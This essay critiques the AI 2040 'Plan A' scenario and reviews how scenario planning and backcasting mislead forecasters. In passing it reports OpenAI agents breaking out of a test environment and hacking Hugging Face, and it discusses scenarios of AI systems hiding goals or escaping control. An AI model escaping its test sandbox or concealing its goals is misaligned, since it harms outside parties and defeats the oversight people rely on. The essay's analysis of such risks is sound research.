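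Readers have found gaps in AI 2040 that its own test should have caught. One commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies, given that it has legal powers to do so and that candidates in an election about AI would compete to offer the boldest answer. Another reader, whom Zvi quotes, questioned the plan to put new Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival power could easily seize or destroy them. He could not see Canadian voters agreeing to this, especially if they learned their country had been picked as a soft target.

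One reader of the scrutiny post pointed out that the equilibrium question assumes governments follow their interests, but some leaders act on ego or whim.

### An "optimistic forecast"

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, spent a year as a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project, mostly criticising drafts. The project then paid him to write up his remaining objections for the launch, and he says nobody there reviewed the piece.

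He calls AI 2040 an optimistic forecast because it mixes prediction with recommendation. Readers cannot tell which events the authors want, which they merely accept, and which they included for realism. The handover to AI is the clearest case. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and the handover comes in 2040. Ngo wants it to be far slower, because ordinary people could not understand and consent to such a change in two years. According to Zvi, the authors would prefer a slower handover too. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, notes that the scenario suggests the handover will go well but avoids calling it wise.

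This is a serious weakness in a normative scenario. If the authors would prefer a different end state, readers need to know what forced the compromise. Larsen's answer is a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. The supplement helps anyone who reads it, but Zvi expects most people to know the plan only from a few sentences.

Ngo also advised the team to remove every date after the deal, since the pace afterward would depend on research results and votes that nobody can foresee. He worried that people would remember only that the plan hands power to AI by 2040. Zvi disagrees because he thinks a story like this needs dates and that critics would have mocked one without them.

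Ngo also objects that describing America and China as racing makes a race more likely. He expects AI to cause serious trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, between Republicans and Democrats in America and between the Communist Party and the population in China. Leaders who fear for their position at home might slow AI down without any treaty. A treaty that built on existing domestic rules would also be sturdier and harder for a government to use to gather power.

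Kokotajlo now largely agrees with the practical part of this. He told Lawfare that the team wrote about a race because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms, but that Ngo may be right. He also regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. By his interview with 80,000 Hours, he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that the team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August and that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

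The team noticed the missing technology by writing the story, but it changed its emphasis only after publication, even though it had heard Ngo's criticism beforehand. Writing a detailed plot may be a better way to find a missing technology than to find a doubtful assumption that runs through the whole story.

### What happens if the deal breaks down

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson compares Plan A to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The plan holds back new algorithms while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, governments could race with all those chips and every algorithm the deal had made public but banned.

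How much faster the resulting race would be depends on how much a tenfold increase in computing power speeds up research. If it multiplies research speed by *s*, a 100-fold increase multiplies it by *s*² and a 10,000-fold increase by *s*⁴. People connected with the project have used at least three values of *s*. The table applies each value to an *intelligence explosion* (a runaway process of AI improving AI) that would have taken a year without the extra chips.

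| Speed-up from ten times the computing power | Who uses it | Duration if the deal fails in 2033 | Duration if it fails in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Kokotajlo, speaking to Lawfare | 6 weeks | 4 to 5 days |
| 5 | Davidson, citing the project | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 | Larsen | 10 days | 7 hours |

Larsen's figure is for a tenfold cut in computing power, and the table's numbers hold only if an increase works the same way. The last column is more arithmetic than forecast, because nobody has evidence about a 10,000-fold change. But even under the mildest estimate for 2033, a year of progress would take six weeks, leaving little time to notice a mistake.

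How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson points out that if extinction was already 99% likely, a faster explosion cannot make things much worse. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented any explosion, the plan would have created a new danger.

The team proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country could disable the other's new data centres, either with built-in switches or because the chips stop working without regular coded messages from the rival. Kokotajlo describes this as a fail-safe. He fears that without it, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres and start a war.

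Davidson doubts that a government would notice cheating within days, or could destroy the data centres quickly enough if it did. His main worry is that it would choose not to attack. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when nobody attacks, this kind works only if the cheated country is prepared to attack, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return, and probably its chip factories and robots too. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because both countries would fall back on chips stored since before the deal, and China's computing power would drop from about half of America's to a tenth.

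Kokotajlo replies that leaders frightened enough to launch missiles would also be frightened enough to press a switch. This addresses the danger of war, but it does not quite answer Davidson's objection that the fear may fade as presidents change and the data centres become more valuable.

The team's estimates suggest it expects most breakdowns of the deal to be survivable. Kokotajlo gives Plan A about a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe, and the reply on the team's behalf gave the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly degrading. If both figures are right, at most about 30% of failed deals end in catastrophe, even if every catastrophe follows a failed deal. That is hard to reconcile with a two-week race to superintelligence, unless destroying data centres usually works or most failed deals decay without a sudden race. But the two figures come from separate conversations and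 may not describe the same thing.

Davidson would start the other way round, by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, which is much easier than destroying chips they already have. The drawbacks are that better algorithms can leak to covert projects and may produce AI whose reasoning is harder to read. He is unsure which version is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

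### If progress is slower than the team expects

Other critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that the scenario seemed so implausible that he did not know where to start. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks diminishing returns make a runaway intelligence explosion improbable. He also thinks Plan A's controls violate at least the spirit of constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Zvi accepts the premise but concedes that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

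Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to the charge of surveillance by comparing the chip rules to the regulation of eggs and milk. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. The comparison works for those rules but less well for publishing all AI research or giving a foreign rival the means to switch off a data centre, since dairy farmers face no similar requirements.

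Doubts about the predicted economic growth are less damaging to the plan than doubts about AI progress. Ngo points to a gap between AI's test scores and its effects on the world, and he expects it to take 10 to 20 years for control over AI to become as important as control over the American or Chinese military. If businesses are slow to adopt AI, the growth forecast would be too high, but the case for a deal would be largely unaffected because companies could still use AI to build superintelligence internally. There would be much less reason for a deal if AI stopped improving.

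Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, does not know which side is right and proposes a bargain. Both sides would agree now on a set of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happened. Each side could accept because it expects its own forecast to be correct. Zvi doubts that anyone would honour the agreement. Unemployment could also be a poor trigger. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, so an intelligence explosion might begin while most people still had jobs. A trigger based on how much AI research is done by AI would probably come sooner.

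### How AI 2027's predictions stood by late 2026

In August, Lawfare asked Kokotajlo about research suggesting that AI still lacked creativity. He pointed out that the most important predictions in AI 2027 were not due yet, since the scenario has AI automating AI research in 2027.

AI 2027's predictions had done well. Astral Codex Ten credits it with foreseeing the rise and rapid takeover of coding agents in early 2026. AI 2027 also predicted that the length of the tasks AI could complete would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. 80,000 Hours reports that this seems to be coming true, although METR's tests are now too easy to show it clearly for the best models. Kokotajlo says that AI companies' revenue has grown more than the scenario predicted.

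The team's forecasts changed more than the scenario's reputation suggests. Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 when he began writing and 2028 by publication. It moved to 2030 by late 2025 and back to about 2028 by August 2026. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been the most likely year, while its medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because AI might arrive a few years or many decades late, and the small chances of a long delay push the median later.

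Coding agents were the main reason for the latest change. In an early 2026 update, AI Futures Project reported that these agents had improved faster than expected over the previous few months. Kokotajlo had estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 5.5 months. He reduced this to 4 months, which means it grows eightfold in a year instead of about four and a half times. He also lowered his threshold for when AI could automate coding, from reliably completing tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one.

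This is a good record, but it provides little evidence about the risks AI 2027 put first. Most of the people praising it are its authors or sympathetic to them, and its opening pages described events only a few months away. A scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 was a harder test of his judgement. It correctly predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though he says it overestimated how persuasive AI would be. Neither success shows that an AI system like Agent-4 would hide its goals, or that its developer would continue regardless.

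The closest real event came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. They were trying to complete the test, and no one has identified a long-term goal behind their actions, so this was a loss of control but not the kind of scheming that AI 2027 describes. According to Lawfare, the incident led Kokotajlo to revise his view of what governments might do, raising his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and cutting his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%.

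## How exploratory scenarios mislead

Planners write exploratory scenarios partly to correct their own thinking, because most people expect the future to resemble the present and are too sure of their guesses. Scenarios sometimes help, but they also introduce errors. A reader may overestimate the chance of a future because the story about it is good, and an institution may prepare for one kind of crisis because its staff keep writing about it.

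### Judging a future by how easily it comes to mind

When people have no statistics about an event, they often judge its likelihood by trying to imagine how it would happen. If a path comes to mind easily, the event seems likely. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) compares this shortcut to running a computer model and seeing how readily it produces the outcome.

Their best-known demonstration is about disappointment. Two men share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic, and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. When the psychologists asked students which man would be more upset, 96% picked the second. Both men had expected to miss their planes and did, so the only difference is that it is easier to imagine saving five minutes than thirty.

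In another experiment, students read about Mr Jones, who dies when a drugged teenager drives a truck into his car. One group read that he had taken an unusual route home, and another that he had left work early. The students then completed the sentence "If only..." on behalf of his family and friends. In the first group, 33 answers changed the route, compared with 8 in the second. Nobody wrote that he would have survived by reaching the junction two or three seconds earlier. Students also tended to change something about the person they were thinking about. In a version that included more detail about the teenager, 68% of the students who answered for the teenager's relatives removed him from the scene, compared with 28% of those who answered for Jones's relatives.

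A story set inside one AI company may lead readers to focus on remedies inside that company, such as better tests, and overlook chip suppliers or customers who could also have prevented the disaster. Retelling the story from a supplier's position is an easy way to check for this.

Kahneman and Tversky also hypothesized that people would overrate futures with dramatic turning points and underrate slow change, though nobody had tested this at the time. An AI scenario set with this bias would contain several sudden attacks or escapes, and few futures in which officials rely on AI advice a little more each year until nobody can do the work without it. The British scenarios of 2026 mostly avoid this, since unhealthy dependence appears in four of the five. Other teams could check their sets by noting whether each harm arrives in a day or over several years.

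They also expected people to favour an event with one plausible story over an event that could happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose 20 different AI faults each have an independent 2% chance of shutting down a hospital's computers by 2030. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. An official who has just read a convincing story about a cyberattack with a 10% chance of happening will probably worry more about the attack than about the faults. It would help to first estimate the chance of a shutdown from any cause, using records of past failures if the hospital has them.

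### How added detail persuades

Adding an event to a story can make the story seem more probable, although it can't make it more probable. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the classic experiment. Students read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

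Many people still made the error when Tversky and Kahneman changed the question. They had another group rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gave people less reason to take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Students may also use the word "probable" loosely. When the researchers instead asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, the error rate fell, but only to 56%.

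Professional forecasters have made the mistake of rating a detailed scenario as more likely than one of the events in it. At a conference in Istanbul in July 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

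These figures show that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which one was wrong. The first group may have overlooked Poland, and a scenario that reminded them of it would have helped them. A reader who learns of a new path to a disaster should often raise her estimate of the disaster. The mistake is to give the detailed path a higher probability than the disaster itself.

One official might estimate the chance that an AI system escapes human control by 2030. Another might estimate the chance that, by the same year, AI automates AI research, an arms race leads governments to dismiss the warnings, and a system with hidden goals then escapes control. The second official could easily give the higher figure, even though the second scenario is one way the first could happen and so can't be more likely. Nobody would notice the mistake without comparing the two questions, and a briefing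 that contains only the full story leaves out the first.

Some ways of asking the question help a lot. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many both were over 55 and had had one. The table gives the share of students whose second answer was higher than their first.

| How the researchers asked | Students who made the error |
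| --- | --- |
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after also estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, with the extra estimate | 11% |

A workshop organiser could make both changes by saying, "Imagine 100 worlds that start out like ours. In how many does an AI system escape human control? In how many is there an arms race? In how many do both happen?" This may work less well than the survey question, because 100 men are easier to picture than 100 possible worlds.

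Teaching people statistics is a less reliable way to prevent this error. When graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated both statements about Linda, only 36% rated the longer one as more probable. But statistical training made no difference when each person saw only one of the statements. Officials reading a single scenario are in much the same position, because they have no shorter version to compare it with.

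People may make this error because they answer a different question. A break in relations would be fairly likely if Russia had invaded Poland, and readers may report that probability instead of the probability of both events. Tversky and Kahneman tested this explanation with the heart attack survey. Students who made the error estimated, on average, that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Others, asked what share of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, said 59%. The first group had therefore not simply answered the second question, although the researchers think the higher figure may have raised their estimates.

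### When the probabilities add up to more than 100%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about 20 years measuring the accuracy of political experts, also took some of them through scenario exercises. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely. The effect was greater for experts than for other educated people, and for scenarios of change than for those where things stayed the same. As a result, the probabilities people gave to alternative futures could add up to well over 100%, and adding detail to the scenarios raised the total further.

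Tetlock distinguished "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own, from "hedgehogs", who fit most things into one big idea. Foxes usually forecast better. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when a result surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But scenario exercises inflated the foxes' estimates more than the hedgehogs', probably because foxes take unfamiliar possibilities seriously. Limited evidence also suggested that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially for foxes. An organisation that recruits open-minded people to think about AI may therefore be more prone to these errors than one run by dogmatists.

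Suppose an official reads the five British scenarios one at a time and gives them chances of 25%, 20%, 35%, 30% and 30%, which add up to 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 would reduce the total to 100%, but a scenario that seemed more likely because it had more detail would keep its advantage. The rescaled figures would also leave no room for a future unlike any of the five. The official would do better to set aside a share for "none of these" first, then divide the rest among the five while looking at all their summaries on one page.

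The same check works within a scenario. The Centre for Future Generations gave each of its stories two endings, so a reader can estimate the chance of a story and later, separately, the chance of each ending. If the endings' chances add up to more than the story's, she should reconsider all three estimates. Lowering the endings' chances until they fit might be wrong, because estimating them may have reminded her of something she had missed. In Tetlock's exercises, when experts saw that their own estimates were inconsistent, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the estimates they had made during the exercise.

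### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

The people who would use AI scenarios are often overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that when about 2,000 national security officials gave statements a 90% chance of being true, the statements were true only 58% of the time. 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer. Advocates of scenario planning hope that seeing several different futures will make such people less sure of any one.

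Early experiments disagree about whether scenarios make people more confident in their forecasts. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on scenarios and managers' judgement, all using students. In the first, from 1993, Schoemaker had business students forecast quantities they had chosen themselves, such as a company's market share, and give a range around each forecast. The ranges widened after the students used scenarios, meaning they had become less confident. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek had psychology students forecast social statistics, such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago, decades ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident than students who read none.

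Kuhn and Sniezek's result is probably more reliable than Schoemaker's, because they had a control group and he did not. His students might have widened their ranges only because they were considering the question a second time. But the tasks also differed. Schoemaker's students knew something about their topics, whereas few psychology students have views on Chicago's murder rate in 50 years' time, so a scenario may have given them their first reason to believe any figure.

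Schoemaker thought scenarios used one bias to counteract another. A detailed story makes an unusual future feel more likely than it is, which can widen a range of expected outcomes that was too narrow. This depends on the story being believable. A note to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* reports that when Schoemaker asked people for reasons why an extreme outcome might happen, their ranges sometimes shrank because they didn't believe their own reasons. An unconvincing story about runaway AI could similarly leave a sceptical minister more certain that it will never happen. If sceptics reviewed the draft and marked the first event they didn't believe, the writers would see where it needs work.

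The third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, studied *framing bias*, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, an AI filter that "stops 90% of attacks" sounds better than one that "lets 10% through". Phadnis and colleagues report that using scenarios reduced this bias and that the students thought their decisions had improved. The reduction in bias is encouraging, but the students' opinion is weaker evidence because people are poor judges of whether a method has helped them.

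### What happened when experts used scenarios

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on experts. American transport agencies were choosing what to build for freight over the next 30 years and invited planners, shipping executives, academics and others to one-day workshops. Each expert filled in a questionnaire a few days beforehand, saying whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. Each then read one of three or four scenarios.

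In the morning, the experts met in groups, one for each scenario. They divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in their scenario, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and filled in the questionnaire again. In the afternoon, the groups compared results, looked for investments that did well in most scenarios, and answered the questionnaire a third time.

Seeing all the scenarios hardly affected the experts' overall confidence. At an ocean port, their average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it. At a state transport department, the spread of answers from "highly certain" to "highly uncertain" did not change significantly. Yet experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of the 343 judgements at the transport department and 70% of the 285 at the port, with increases and decreases in confidence roughly cancelling out.

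There was no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. This makes the 55% and 70% hard to interpret. Someone who answers the same questionnaire twice within a week will probably change a few answers by a point without having learned anything, and the port's seven-point scale makes such small changes easier.

The morning results are more informative because they show the direction of the changes. At the port, experts changed 288 of 404 judgements after working with a single scenario. The table sorts these changes by how the group had rated the investment in its scenario.

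| Group's rating of the investment | Changed judgements | Became more favourable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful | 62 | 39 (63%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48%) |
| Wasteful | 70 | 22 (31%) |

Experts who had spent the morning on a scenario that needed a new rail line tended to favour the line afterwards, a pattern that random variation would not produce. They did so even though the questionnaire asked what the agency should do over 30 years, not in that scenario. The researchers had assigned scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the experts had not chosen ones that suited their views. Colleagues may have caused part of the effect, since each expert had just heard the others explain their votes.

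Experts at the port who had been completely certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, about half the overall rate. That is reassuring if they had good reasons to be certain, but scenarios may have the least effect on people with the most fixed views, whom scenario planners most want to reach.

A ministry could easily repeat this mistake with AI. If one team reads only Transformation Economy before a budget meeting and another reads only Open Frontier, they will probably choose different priorities just because they read different scenarios. The ministry can avoid this by having everyone rate each programme in every scenario before anyone recommends a programme. If there isn't time, the teams can at least swap scenarios halfway through.

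Phadnis and colleagues held a third workshop, at a federal transport agency, to see whether scenarios made people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts chose between four strategies, from building specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for that kind of infrastructure and deciding later. They chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. The second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23% of choices, and the most flexible from 7% to 11%.

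This is probably the scenarios' most useful effect, since flexibility is valuable when nobody knows which future is coming. For AI, it might mean hiring testers who can move between biological and cyber risks instead of building a laboratory for only one. But the questionnaire described how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the right answer. Flexibility can also be a way of putting off work that has to start early, such as verification research.

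### A best case and a worst case

Many reports include optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to encourage readers to plan for a range of outcomes. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested this on 68 business students in a forecasting course. Each student saw 20 weeks of sales for six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's demand for each, and decided how many of each to make, up to 750 units in total. Some students saw only the sales figures, while others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language.

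Demand varied randomly around 125 units, so the right forecast was always 125. The service level in the table is roughly the chance of making enough of a product to meet demand, averaged over the six products.

| | Average forecast error | Service level | Expected total sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scenarios | 16.9 units | 44.9% | 665 units |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 units | 42.2% | 628 units |
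| Strong scenarios | 23.4 units | 42.6% | 643 units |

The students with scenarios made worse forecasts and worse production decisions. They were also as overconfident as the others about how much demand could vary. When the researchers replaced everyone's forecasts with those of a commercial program and recalculated the production decisions, the differences between the groups were no longer significant, so the worse forecasts probably caused the worse decisions.

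After a week of high sales, the students seem to have believed the optimistic scenario and ignored the pessimistic one, and after a week of low sales they seem to have done the opposite. People tend to read too much into the most recent number even without scenarios. For the steadier products, each unit by which last week's sales exceeded the average added about 1.1 units to the forecasts of students without scenarios and about 1.5 units to those of students with them.

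The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage. Demand was random, so the scenarios contained no useful information and responding to them could only make forecasts worse, whereas a real scenario might tell a planner something she didn't know. Still, the students rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts, which is a good reason to distrust workshop self-evaluations based on asking participants whether they found the day helpful.

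A single model release is weak evidence for either Take-Off or Slow Burn, but AI planners get a steady supply of recent numbers and may give the latest ones too much weight. Take-Off will seem like the sensible scenario to plan for after an impressive release, and Slow Burn will after a disappointing one. Goodwin and colleagues suggest having separate groups work on the optimistic and pessimistic cases, appointing devil's advocates, or combining people's judgement with statistical forecasts. A planner could also decide in advance what evidence would make her favour one scenario, such as three consecutive measurements above the trend, and ignore smaller surprises.

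### Surprise attack at RAND

The choice of scenarios can distort priorities even if everyone judges each one correctly. The psychologist Nancy Kanwisher argued that this had happened in American nuclear planning. According to *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), she pointed out that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely.

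A country that plans for a surprise attack expects to lose its missiles within minutes of a warning. To be able to launch them before then, it keeps them on high alert and designs its chain of command for speed. Kanwisher argued that this made other disasters more likely, because a false alarm or a rogue officer is more dangerous when there is little time to stop a launch.

Planners had a reasonable case for using the surprise attack scenario. American strategy depended on being able to retaliate after any Soviet attack, and Scouras explains that planners tested this against what they saw as the most demanding case, a massive surprise attack. If enough weapons survived that, enough would survive a slower crisis too. But the scenario was a poor test of whether a tired officer would misread a radar screen, and planners needed different scenarios for that.

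The 90% figure also doesn't prove that the scenarios caused the policy. Fear of surprise attack was widespread in 1960, less than 20 years after Pearl Harbor, and *Bolts from the Blue, Monsters Under the Bed* (McDonnell, 2017) says it was prominent in American nuclear policy for nearly five decades. RAND's analysts may have written about surprise because the government was already worried about it. Even so, scenarios that repeat a fear their readers already have are unlikely to correct it.

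Nuclear scenarios also rarely explained what political purpose a government would have for using nuclear weapons, though they described what could be done once somebody did. Michaels, in *Politically Unthinkable*, thinks this is still true. He quotes a group of experts who complained in 1983 that strategists often left out the political developments that might lead to war. Without those, a planner can't see where diplomacy could have prevented the war.

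A set of AI scenarios with the same fault might begin every story with a race between the United States and China. The natural advice would be to move faster, but a government that did so would have less time to test its systems, making accidents more likely. To find such assumptions, the team can list what all its scenarios have in common and then write at least one in which the most important of these is false. It should also ask why each government, company or criminal does what the story requires. RAND itself later tried to broaden its range. *How Nuclear War Might Start* (Digby, Millot and Schwabe, 1988), written at the request of a Pentagon office, presented varied scenarios for the early 21st century and paid attention to political as well as technological conditions.

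Fear makes such distortions harder to correct, because people who are frightened of an outcome tend to stop asking how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson, for example, link the hunt for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq to the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. A government that applied the doctrine to AI would be willing to spend up to a hundred times as much on a 1% threat as the expected damage justifies.

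Montgomery and Nelson recommend scenarios that depart from reality as little as possible and assume no heroic technological progress. This advice would exclude some fantasies, but it is risky for AI. A writer who followed it strictly in 2020 would probably have rejected a story in which a company's AI agents break out of a test and hack another company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Montgomery and Nelson's other suggestion, to spread attention over many kinds of scenario, has held up better.

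### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

RCP8.5, a climate scenario published in 2011, was sound when it was written but later misled readers. In it, greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface by 2100. It came from the high end of the scenarios that assumed no climate policy. But many later studies called it "business as usual", and readers took it for the future we would get if governments did nothing new.

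RCP8.5 describes a world without climate policy, but its emissions are near the top of the range modelled for such a world, so most of the other scenarios have lower emissions. In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that RCP8.5 would require about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and that the world was heading for roughly 3°C of warming rather than 5°C. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway the same year by showing that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1%. That match supports using RCP8.5 for the next decade or two, but it is weak evidence about 2100, because most of the extra coal use comes later.

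The critics have largely won the argument about emissions. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, noted that such high emissions were considered unlikely. By 2026 the researchers designing scenarios for the next round of climate models had judged them implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions, and the highest emissions in their new range are lower. Severe warming is still possible because the climate could be more sensitive to greenhouse gases than expected, and RCP8.5 is still useful for studying how the climate behaves under extreme conditions.

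The British AI scenarios are easy to misread in the same way. A campaigner could easily present Take-Off as what will happen unless Britain acts, even though Slow Burn also includes no new British policy. Printing each scenario's place in the range next to its name, for example "Take-Off (upper end of plausible capability)", would make this harder to do by accident.

Scenarios also need an expiry date. Researchers kept using RCP8.5 partly because it let them compare their results with earlier studies, and the number of those studies grew as they kept using it. AI scenarios can go out of date much faster, at the low end of the range as well as the high end. *AI Disappoints* did so within three years.

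## How backcasting misleads

A backcast starts from success, so every step the planner writes down is one that worked. This is a good way to find out what a goal requires, but it gives her little idea of how often such routes fail. She may also come to believe a step will work only because the plan needs it.

### The odds of a long route

Suppose a route to an AI treaty has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding if all the earlier ones have. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.8^8, or about 17%. No single step looks weak, so a minister who checks the plan one step at a time could approve every step without noticing that the plan will probably fail. Each step would need about a 92% chance of succeeding for the whole route to have a 50% chance.

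Preparing several routes raises the chance that at least one works. If three independent routes each have a 16.8% chance of working, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.168)^3, or about 42%.

But the routes are unlikely to be independent. Most routes to safe AI need leaders who take the danger seriously, officials who understand the technology, and enough time. A war over Taiwan could wreck a treaty, a joint research project and a voluntary agreement between companies all at once. The table shows the chance that at least one of three eight-step routes works when they share some steps, if each step still has an 80% chance of success.

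| Steps that all three routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
| --- | --- |
| None | 42% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 4 | 33% |
| 6 | 25% |
| All 8 | 17% |

A backup route is therefore most useful if it avoids the steps on which the main route is likely to fail. A safety programme inside the leading company is a better backup for a treaty than a second treaty with different inspectors. Shared steps also deserve extra work. If the routes have four steps in common, raising the chance that one of them succeeds from 80% to 90% adds about four percentage points to the overall chance of success. The same improvement to a step that only one route uses adds less than one point.

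This arithmetic can also make a plan look worse than it is. The probability of each step should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, which is hard to imagine from the present. American inspectors in Chinese data centres seem improbable in 2026, but would be much less so after both governments had ratified a treaty requiring them. The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. A planner who splits "both countries ratify" into three events at 80% each cuts its probability from 80% to 51% without learning anything new.

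Second attempts matter even more. If every failed step could be retried once, independently, each step would succeed 96% of the time and the whole route 72% of the time. Planners should therefore state which steps can be retried, such as a failed summit, and which can't be undone, such as releasing a model for anyone to download.

In an AI plan, the warning sign is a list of milestones without probabilities. The planner can write beside each milestone its probability given the earlier ones, multiply these, and compare the result with her direct estimate for the whole plan. If the product is 17% and her direct estimate is 60%, she has probably either missed a dependency between the steps or been too hopeful about the plan.

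### Wanting the plan to work

The 80% figures are suspect because the people who supply them usually want the plan to succeed. *Desirability bias* is the tendency to think a future more likely because one wants it. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) looked for it in six *Delphi studies*, surveys in which experts give estimates separately, see how the rest of the panel answered, and revise their own over several rounds. The experts consistently rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable developments as less probable. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

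Feedback from a panel cannot correct a hope that all its members share, because that hope also skews the average answer. Ecken and colleagues think decisions are most likely to suffer in this case.

Some of the gap may be justified. Experts may want a technology because they know it is practical, and people work to bring about what they want, which makes it likelier. But even a modest bias compounds over a plan with many steps. If a planner gives each of eight steps an 80% chance when the right figure is 70%, she will estimate a 17% chance of success for the whole plan when the true figure is 6%.

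A panel of treaty supporters would probably overrate each step towards a treaty and underrate the ways it could collapse. Similarly, nearly all the experts the Foresight Institute interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, so they are a poor panel for judging how likely that future is.

Ecken and colleagues propose a procedure for measuring the bias after a survey is over. A planner can more simply ask each expert how much they want a milestone as well as how likely they think it is. If those who want it say 50% and those who don't much care say 20%, she should be wary of the higher figure. But people who don't care may know less about the subject, so the lower figure isn't necessarily right. Opponents are a worse comparison, since their bias probably runs the other way. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* argues that organisers can reduce this bias and several others by designing the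 survey more carefully.

### Why plans run late

People usually expect to finish a task sooner than they do, even when they know that similar tasks have taken longer. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, trace part of it to planning itself. People imagine steps that lead to success, leave out most of what could interrupt the plan, and then treat this sequence as a forecast.

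In one of their experiments, 125 adults carried out projects of their own, such as renovating a bathroom. On average, they expected to finish 3.25 days before the deadline but finished 2.15 days before it. Yet they estimated that the work itself would take an average of 17.4 hours, and it took 17.3. The delays came from outside the task, or from putting it off.

An engineer may likewise know how many months of work an inspection device needs and still be badly wrong about when inspectors will have it, because the project also has to wait for a budget, security clearances and perhaps an election.

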